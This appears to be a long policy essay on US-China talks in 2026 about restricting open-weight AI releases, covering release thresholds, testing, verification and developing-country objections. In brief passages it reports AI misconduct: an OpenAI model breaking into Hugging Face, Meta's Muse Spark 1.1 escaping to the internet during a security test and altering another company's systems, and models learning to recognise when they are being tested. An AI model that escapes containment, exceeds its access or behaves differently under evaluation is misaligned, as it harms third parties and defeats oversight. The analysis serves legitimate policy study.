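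Chinese motives are mixed too. The ministry says that its catalogue targets no particular country, and malicious code in terrorist hands is a real danger to China. But the same draft would restrict advanced chip designs and methods of making solar panels, which are valuable to foreign manufacturers but of little use to terrorists. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times defended the draft partly as a way to keep core technology from leaving the country. If the ministry began refusing licences for open releases, American officials could reasonably wonder whether it was trying to prevent misuse or to keep technology from foreign competitors.

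A joint release threshold would deny the rival less than these measures do. The United States already has closed models stronger than Kimi K3, so if China had kept K3's weights private, the United States would have lost a cheap product but no capability. Chinese developers would also lose little technology, because American companies don't publish their best models. The main loss would be commercial and would fall on Chinese companies.

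In return for a restriction on releases, Washington could offer to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference asked for this more often than anything else, according to Graylin. It would benefit some of the companies that a threshold would hurt, much as satellite launches compensated the Russian rocket makers who gave up their Indian sale. Graylin also records the objection that this would transfer real capability to China in exchange for goodwill. That objection would be weaker if the United States got a specific restriction on releases, because it could check for itself whether Chinese companies complied.

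## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI so far?

Washington and Beijing have both confirmed that they agree people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials will hold a dialogue on AI, and that they will set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials have described further agreements, including one aimed at non-state actors, but Beijing has not clearly confirmed them. The two governments have not publicly agreed to restrict any open-weight release.

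### Geneva and Lima

The first talks took place under President Biden. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that the two countries recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023, met in Geneva six months later and achieved modest results. Accounts of the agenda differ. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) lists AI risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern.

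Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China also seems to have seen the talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as climate talks had been, whereas the United States wanted a specialised forum for managing AI risks.

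Later in 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the present dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It required little of either country, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch its missiles and neither could check whether the other complied. It also applied only to the two countries themselves and did nothing to keep AI from anyone else.

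The change of American administration in January 2025 ended the Geneva talks, but the mismatch probably better explains why they had achieved so little by then.

### Bessent's protocol

The statement closest to a nonproliferation agreement came on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The Reuters report *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) adds that officials feared criminals or terrorists might use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt financial markets.

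China confirmed much less. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reported that Guo had confirmed Bessent's remarks, but the words it quotes confirm only the dialogue. TechCentral reported that both governments had announced cooperation against non-state actors, which also goes further than Guo's statement.

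Bessent also described the plan in terms China would have found hard to endorse. He said there would probably be no talks if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put in its own best practices and values and "roll those out to the world". China had objected to the Missile Technology Control Regime partly because other governments had written its rules.

### The New York talks

In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead talks on AI in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo told Reuters the two sides might at most agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. Four days before the talks, Bessent said he expected them to cover "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*, Axios), so open weights were on the American agenda,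 at least.

On 20 September Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but a Xinhua summary did not address the proposal. Neither side announced anything about open-weight models.

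Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The United States therefore withheld the concession most likely to interest China.

Economic officials led both delegations, which avoided the mismatch at Geneva. Officials who also negotiate tariffs can offer commercial rewards, as Washington did when it let Russian and Chinese rockets launch American satellites. But a trade dispute could undermine an AI promise made in trade talks, much as American arms sales to Taiwan undermined China's missile promises.

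### One agreement under two names

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the lists' passages on AI side by side. The American passage comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese passage matches the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

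| Point | American passage | Chinese passage |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | The two will establish a communication channel | The same |
| Which risks or incidents | Not stated | Not stated |
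| Non-state actors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The wording of the two 2026 passages is so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated it together. Washington and Moscow also submitted separate, identical texts in 1967, but those were drafts of a treaty with obligations. The 2026 passages do not oblige either government to test, withhold or report on a model. Neither includes the protocol Bessent described in May.

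The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, yet the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little in itself, but the mismatch means that one government's claim that something has been agreed is weak evidence of what the other will do.

The Chinese list is more specific about illegal drugs. According to it, the two countries' police jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. The two governments can evidently act together against criminals when they agree on who and what to look for.

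Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a somewhat stronger account of the AI talks. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the leaders agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This is compatible with Bessent's statement in May, but Wang did not say whose misuse they had in mind. The phrase could cover misuse by terrorists, by ordinary fraudsters or by another government against China.

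### A channel for which incidents?

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

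Under the current texts, Washington could treat a case like the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face as a private company's affair, and Beijing could do the same if a Chinese company published a dangerous model. A narrow channel could still be useful. If one government learned that a terrorist group was using a particular model to plan an attack, a quick warning might let the other protect the target. Brezhnev's 1977 message about South Africa helped in this way, but the Americans could check it by satellite. A tip about a small group's computers would be much harder to confirm.

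The channel would do little to prevent a dangerous release. In an opinion article for Caixin, a Chinese news organisation, Gilad Abiri writes that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and that talks should next cover what developers must do before release. This is particularly important for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall the weights once they have released them.

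### Kratsios's limit

Washington also limited where the dialogue could lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and added that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

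On 28 September, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang, China's top diplomat, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

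This dispute is about who should make the rules, and it leaves room for a narrow agreement. Kratsios's position would rule out an AI version of Resolution 1540 or an international inspectorate, but it would not obviously prevent the two governments from adopting matching national rules, as the nuclear exporters did. However, a bilateral rule would not cover third countries that publish their own models, and Washington would find it hard to ask those countries to follow the rule while opposing international rules on principle.

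### What happened in November?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, which was also meant to prevent misunderstandings. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same article.

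Testing before release is the agenda item most relevant to open weights. The two governments could not apply a common release threshold without a way to compare their test results. Sharing test methods would therefore be a useful first step, although it would not commit either government to stop a release, whatever the tests showed.

Xi and Trump met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation. He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

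The next day Bessent announced a more definite agreement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. The Xinhua account includes Xi's general remark about human control but mentions no such agreement. If China confirms it, the agreement will extend the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to other forces, but it will still limit only the two governments. Bessent had treated the threat from dangerous models as a reason to cooperate in May, but in this interview he presented it as a reason to compete, saying that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

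BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's supports this.

It is unclear whether the separate exchange due in November took place. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a session in their accounts of Shenzhen, and on 24 November Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met privately or in the last days of November, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. No result has been confirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

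| Claimed agreement | Who announced it | Did the other side confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both leaders | Yes |
| Protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors (May 2026) | Bessent | No; China confirmed a dialogue |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Yes |
| Joint prevention of AI misuse (September 2026) | Wang | Not in the American passage on AI |
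| Humans involved in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account |

### An early stage

The incident channel resembles the measures that Washington and Moscow took to avoid fighting a war by mistake. They set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Those measures made a crisis less dangerous but did not restrict what either country could supply to others. Such restrictions came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they negotiated in separate talks.

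Among the nonproliferation regimes, the closest parallel to where Washington and Beijing stand now is the end of 1974, when some of the other nuclear exporters had accepted Kissinger's invitation to talks. Those exporters had gone further than Washington and Beijing have, because the invitation was expressly about restricting exports. Washington named a comparable purpose in May 2026, but Beijing has publicly accepted only a general dialogue about risks and benefits. The nuclear exporters agreed on a text about thirteen months after the United States approached them.

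Missile exports are a less encouraging comparison. After Deng Xiaoping gave a vague assurance in 1988, the United States needed about three and a half years and a round of sanctions to get a written promise from China. At the current lag behind the frontier, developers could release several more generations of open-weight models in that time.

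## What would an agreement on releases contain?

An agreement on open-weight releases would need a test for models, someone to interpret the results, a consequence for models that fail, and a way for each government to check the other's compliance. The nonproliferation regimes suggest four designs, which the two governments could combine.

### Four designs

| Design | Who measures | Who decides | After a refusal | How cheating would show |
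|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national guidelines, as among the nuclear exporters | Each government tests its own companies' models | Each government, under its own law | The company keeps the weights private or changes the model | The other government tests whatever appears online |
| Shared release threshold, like the missile exporters' 500 kg and 300 km | Each government, using agreed tests | Each government, but a failed test leaves it little choice | The company may change the model and try again | A published model scores above the threshold |
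| No-undercut rule for weights | The government that refuses a release | The second government, after consulting the first | The second government holds back comparable weights while they talk | Comparable weights appear without any consultation |
| Universal duty to legislate, like Resolution 1540 | Each state, if it has testers | Each state, under its new law | Courts punish anyone who publishes anyway | A state has no law, or a dangerous model appears there |

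Parallel guidelines would be the easiest to agree on. In a July 2026 commentary for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander recommend something even looser, in which each side explains what it does about a risk without making its precautions depend on the other's. They cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. Both governments already wanted humans in control, so their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

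That model fits releases less well, because China would be giving something up. Neither government is ready to run such a system. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who can test models mostly cannot stop a release, and those who might be able to stop one lack the expertise to test. CAISI, the American testing centre, licenses nothing, and its agreements with five leading companies are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

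In China, the Ministry of Commerce could refuse an export licence, but it has no testers of its own. The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. The US government has put one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which would make it an awkward partner. The two governments would first have to name testers who are allowed to talk to each other.

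A shared threshold would leave less room for each government to favour its own companies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) finds no technological obstacle to limiting open releases or having outsiders evaluate models. It rates the readiness of capability thresholds as only medium, meaning that defining them still needs significant work. A usable threshold would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and require testers to remove the model's safeguards first. Chinese officials could start from a Chinese text, the AI Safety Governance Framework from a national standards committee. According to Asia Society, it already covers misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and since September 2025 it has included a way of grading risks.

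The no-undercut rule needs more adaptation. A nuclear exporter refuses a particular buyer, whereas published weights go to everyone, so a refusal notice for weights would have to describe a level of capability, such as a score on an agreed test. The notice would reassure a company that a competitor in the other country could not take its users by publishing an equivalent model. But American companies rarely try to publish their best models, so China would send most of the notices. Closed American models usually reach a capability first, so Washington could more usefully warn Beijing months ahead that open-weight models were about to become dangerous in a particular way.

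Only a duty on every country to legislate would cover developers outside the United States and China. It would also be the slowest design to have any effect. Some countries still have not passed the export laws that Resolution 1540 requires, and few governments have anyone who can test a model. It would be easier to ask other countries to adopt a rule that Washington and Beijing had already tried themselves.

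### One release, step by step

Suppose the two governments have agreed on a threshold for cyberattack capability. No company may publish the weights of a model that completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in 30 percent or more of attempts, and any result between 20 and 30 percent counts as near the threshold. A Chinese company wants to publish a new model in June. All the figures in this example are invented, except the cost of a test run.

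In April the company gives the weights to a Chinese government laboratory. The testers remove the model's refusals and train it further in hacking, as OpenAI did with a copy of gpt-oss. The model then completes 5 of 20 attempts, or 25 percent.

Twenty attempts are too few. A model with a true success rate of 35 percent, well above the threshold, would still succeed five times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests. With 100 attempts, it would succeed 25 times or fewer in only about 2 percent of tests. The British testers paid about $46 for each long run with GLM-5.2, so 100 attempts would cost roughly $4,600, and neither government would have a good reason to run far fewer. Biology would be much harder to test, as the Cambridge laboratory trial showed.

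The longer test gives 27 successes in 100. Beijing now notifies Washington of the field, the result and the planned release date, but does not send the weights. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) report the September channel for AI incidents, which could carry such notices if the governments extended it to planned releases.

Washington has 30 days to answer. Its testers reply that, in their own tests, closed models of similar strength did much better when they could use a particular set of ordinary software tools. The Chinese laboratory repeats the test with those tools, and the model succeeds 34% of the time.

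The company can offer the model only as an online service, or give it to selected defenders while it prepares a weaker version for publication. Training the model to refuse more requests would not help, because users can undo that by retraining it. Barnett and colleagues give models that resist such retraining their lowest readiness rating, which is for methods without a working prototype. If the company gives up on publishing, Beijing sends Washington a refusal notice, and Washington consults Beijing before letting an American company publish comparable weights.

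Suppose instead that the company trains a version without some of the hacking material, and it succeeds 18 percent of the time under the same conditions. The company offers it as a service for two weeks and then publishes the weights. American testers download them and run the agreed test. If they get about 18 percent, no further action is needed. If they get 40 percent, Washington cannot get the weights back, but it can protest, ask to see how the Chinese laboratory ran its test, and insist on a longer wait before the company's next release.

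### Checking what anyone can download

Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that governments can rarely examine what a rival has promised to limit, but that open-weight models are an exception because researchers anywhere can download one and check whether it meets an agreed standard. Neither government would have to trust the other or let inspectors into its laboratories. Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, which could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models and possibly red lines for closed ones.

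CAISI already does this kind of checking and has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security. Those reports also criticise the models' ideological alignment, which is unrelated to terrorism. Chinese officials would have more reason to accept an American finding if the testers assessed only weapons and cyberattack risks.

The proposal's weakness is that the check comes after publication, when terrorists can also get the weights. The threat of exposure would therefore have to deter companies and governments in advance. It might deter a government that expected more releases and bargaining, but it would do little to deter a struggling company with one remarkable model.

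If an agreement required companies to offer a model as an online service before releasing its weights, some of the testing could happen before release, as when the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3. Such testing is less thorough, because outsiders cannot retrain a model they can reach only through a company's service. A company could also offer a deliberately weakened version during this period, but testers could later compare it with the published weights, and a large difference would be good evidence of cheating.

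*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check a much more ambitious agreement, which would halt research on more capable models. Several would suit a release agreement. Whistleblowers could reveal that a company had hidden a bad test result, and a government could pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, having paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that the company had followed the rules. This would cost little, though it would not stop a highly competent cheat. Governments could also review a model before its release. American law already lets officials block publication of some patent applications on security grounds.

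The paper also states that testers cannot reliably set an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Although a high score shows that a model is dangerous, a low score may only mean that the testers missed something, so a threshold needs a margin below it, like the band from 20 to 30 percent in the example.

The hardest problem for an agreement to halt research is detecting secret data centres. About half of the innovations used in two well-known models needed less computing power than eight advanced chips provide, and nobody can reliably find every cluster of that size. A release agreement avoids most of this difficulty because a secret model doesn't violate it until somebody publishes the model. Anonymous leaks would still be a problem, since weights could appear online and the government concerned could blame thieves.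 Testers might identify the model, but they could not tell who had posted it, so investigators would depend on whistleblowers and spies.

### Should the talks cover open models at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep release limits out of the current US–China dialogue. They warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to restrain its AI industry, and note that Washington itself encourages open models. They also reject trades, such as giving China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open releases. They think the dialogue might eventually include release limits, after the two sides have built some trust. Meanwhile, they would welcome joint work on making open models more secure.

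In practice this is close to what Loke and Casper propose for the first year or so, since both pairs want experts to compare risks and methods. The two pairs disagree about how long the governments can wait. Loke and Casper think the rules each country makes alone will become harder to align, and that the chance to shape them may soon pass.

The missile talks support part of MacCarthy and Schonander's case, because the promises that Washington extracted from China were fragile. But waiting, as they recommend, has a serious drawback when each new release makes the models that anyone can download more capable. Their worry about raising the subject at all also seems less justified now than it did in July. Bessent expected open weights to come up in September, and in October the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI that writes malicious code. Officials from the two countries could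 compare the reasons for their rules without demanding that the other side change its policy.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a way to restrict dangerous open models that does not depend on a treaty. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. Approved auditors would test models against these standards and certify those that pass. American law would require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model is certified before hosting it. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one.

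This design has an advantage over promises about each country's own developers: it would also cover a French or Indian model above the threshold, because Hugging Face hosts models from around the world. But China blocks Hugging Face, so Beijing would have to impose the same duty on Chinese sites. A certificate required only of foreign models would look like a trade barrier, even if every model had to pass the same tests.

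MacCarthy (2026) corrected this a month later in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which calls for the same review of all models, "open and closed, foreign and domestic", and a ban on those that fail. One common objection is that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. That is true, but the company behind a closed model can notice the abuse and cut it off. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed and judge the release on that result.

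The other objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because weights spread worldwide within minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only law-abiding people, and points out that most people depend on hosting sites and cloud companies that American law can reach. This is partly convincing because the largest models are hard to share secretly. But a terrorist group needs only one copy and a cloud company that doesn't vet its customers. MacCarthy accepts that the law cannot easily reach companies and customers abroad, and therefore wants China's cooperation.

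MacCarthy would also use access to the American market as leverage to get it, which is hard to reconcile with the Brookings commentary's advice not to press China over open models. Restricting that access would also hurt businesses that rely on Chinese models. Chinese open models make up more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and Airbnb reportedly uses one for customer service.

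### Secrets in the tests

A test for dangerous knowledge can itself contain dangerous knowledge. Readers can learn which steps in growing a virus matter from questions about how to repair a failed one, and a detailed cyber test may reveal which attacks a government thinks will work. The American executive order classified its cyber benchmark partly for this reason. Officials will not readily give such material to a rival, and the rival cannot check a threshold that depends on secret questions.

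The two governments could agree on a scale without exchanging their test questions. Each could run its own secret test on several models that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3, and tell the other only the overall results. If both ranked the models in the same order, each would have some reason to believe the other's score for the next one. The United States already has an example of sharing a method without its secrets. Asia Society reports that government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The government and Anthropic then developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other companies.

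Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest subjects to begin with, because neither government wants knowledge of these weapons to reach third parties. Cyberattack is more sensitive, since Washington accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and copying its models. But testers can measure an open-weight model's capabilities best in cyberattack. Biology may be easier to discuss, but a threshold there would rest on the weakest evidence.

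Some useful cooperation on biology needs no threshold. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith suggests common standards for screening orders to private laboratories. Better screening would help regardless of which country's model a terrorist had downloaded. Goldsmith also would not rule out exchanging intelligence with China about people who adapt open models for harm.

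### Who gains from a threshold?

Any limit on open models would help companies that sell closed ones, and small developers might struggle to pay for tests. Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned in 2026 against proposed restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign helped exempt open models from the White House's voluntary safety review.

A high threshold would answer the complaint about cost, because only a few companies build models near it. The advantage to closed-model companies is harder to remove, but governments could reduce it by requiring any company that sells a model above the threshold to show that its safeguards work. They have good reason to do so, because Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test in 2026 and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor,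 and MacCarthy asks why publishing them should exempt the new model from the same testing.

Companies outside the agreement could also gain by publishing models that Chinese and American companies are barred from releasing. A rule for hosting sites would limit this, as would raising the threshold promptly whenever such a model appeared.

### The objection from developing countries

Other governments will ask why two rich rivals should decide which models the rest of the world may download. Earlier treaties included promises about peaceful use to address this kind of complaint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention all recognise a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. SIPRI (2024) notes that none of them obliges a member to hand over any particular technology. Many developing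 countries feel that the promise has meant little.

China has become the leading sponsor of this complaint. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution accepts that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to peace. But it objects to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and calls for control arrangements to be transparent and open to all states. It also describes universal, non-discriminatory agreements as the best way to deal with proliferation.

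Support for the resolution has grown. According to SIPRI, 94 states voted for a new version in 2022 and 105 in 2024, when Brazil, which had just chaired two of the export control groups, switched from abstaining to voting in favour. The 2024 text was harsher on national export controls but softer on the groups, with only a request that they be "transparent and inclusive". The Assembly adopted a fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted by Xinhua, linked it to the rapid development of AI and a widening technological gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned attempts to build a technological "iron curtain".

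A private US–China agreement on open weights would closely resemble the closed arrangements that China criticises. China already tolerates a similar inconsistency by remaining in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and SIPRI found little sign that the resolutions had affected the group's work. The inconsistency would be more damaging with AI, because China has presented its open models as a gift to developing countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it wants a "non-discriminatory" order for export control, and other governments could cite that statement against it.

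Members of the export control groups reject the complaint. New Zealand voted against the 2024 text, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade explained the vote in a statement titled *United Nations General Assembly*. The ministry denies that the restrictions are undue and sees no evidence that removing the groups would help development. Other governments cite studies that found that countries with export controls also trade more in advanced goods. That correlation proves little, because countries that trade heavily in such goods have more reason to adopt controls.

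The old argument over fairness changes when applied to AI. A country that cannot download a strong model loses a tool for its hospitals and universities as well as a weapon, unlike a country that cannot import a long-range missile. But a release threshold would leave every model below it free for anyone to download, and no nuclear or missile control does this for the goods it covers. The fairness objection is therefore weak if the threshold restricts few models, and becomes strong as it restricts more.

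In the agreement, the two governments could promise not to restrict any model below the threshold, to publish the reasons for each refusal, and to let any country that adopts the same rule help revise it. China has already accepted wording that would allow such terms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* records that the chair's statement from the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 endorsed "responsible" international open-source ecosystems.

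Users in developing countries would also need access to the stronger models as online services. Few governments would rely on an American promise of access after the US order of June 2026 cut foreign institutions off from Mythos. They would be somewhat safer if China made the same promise, because a country that lost one service could switch to the other.
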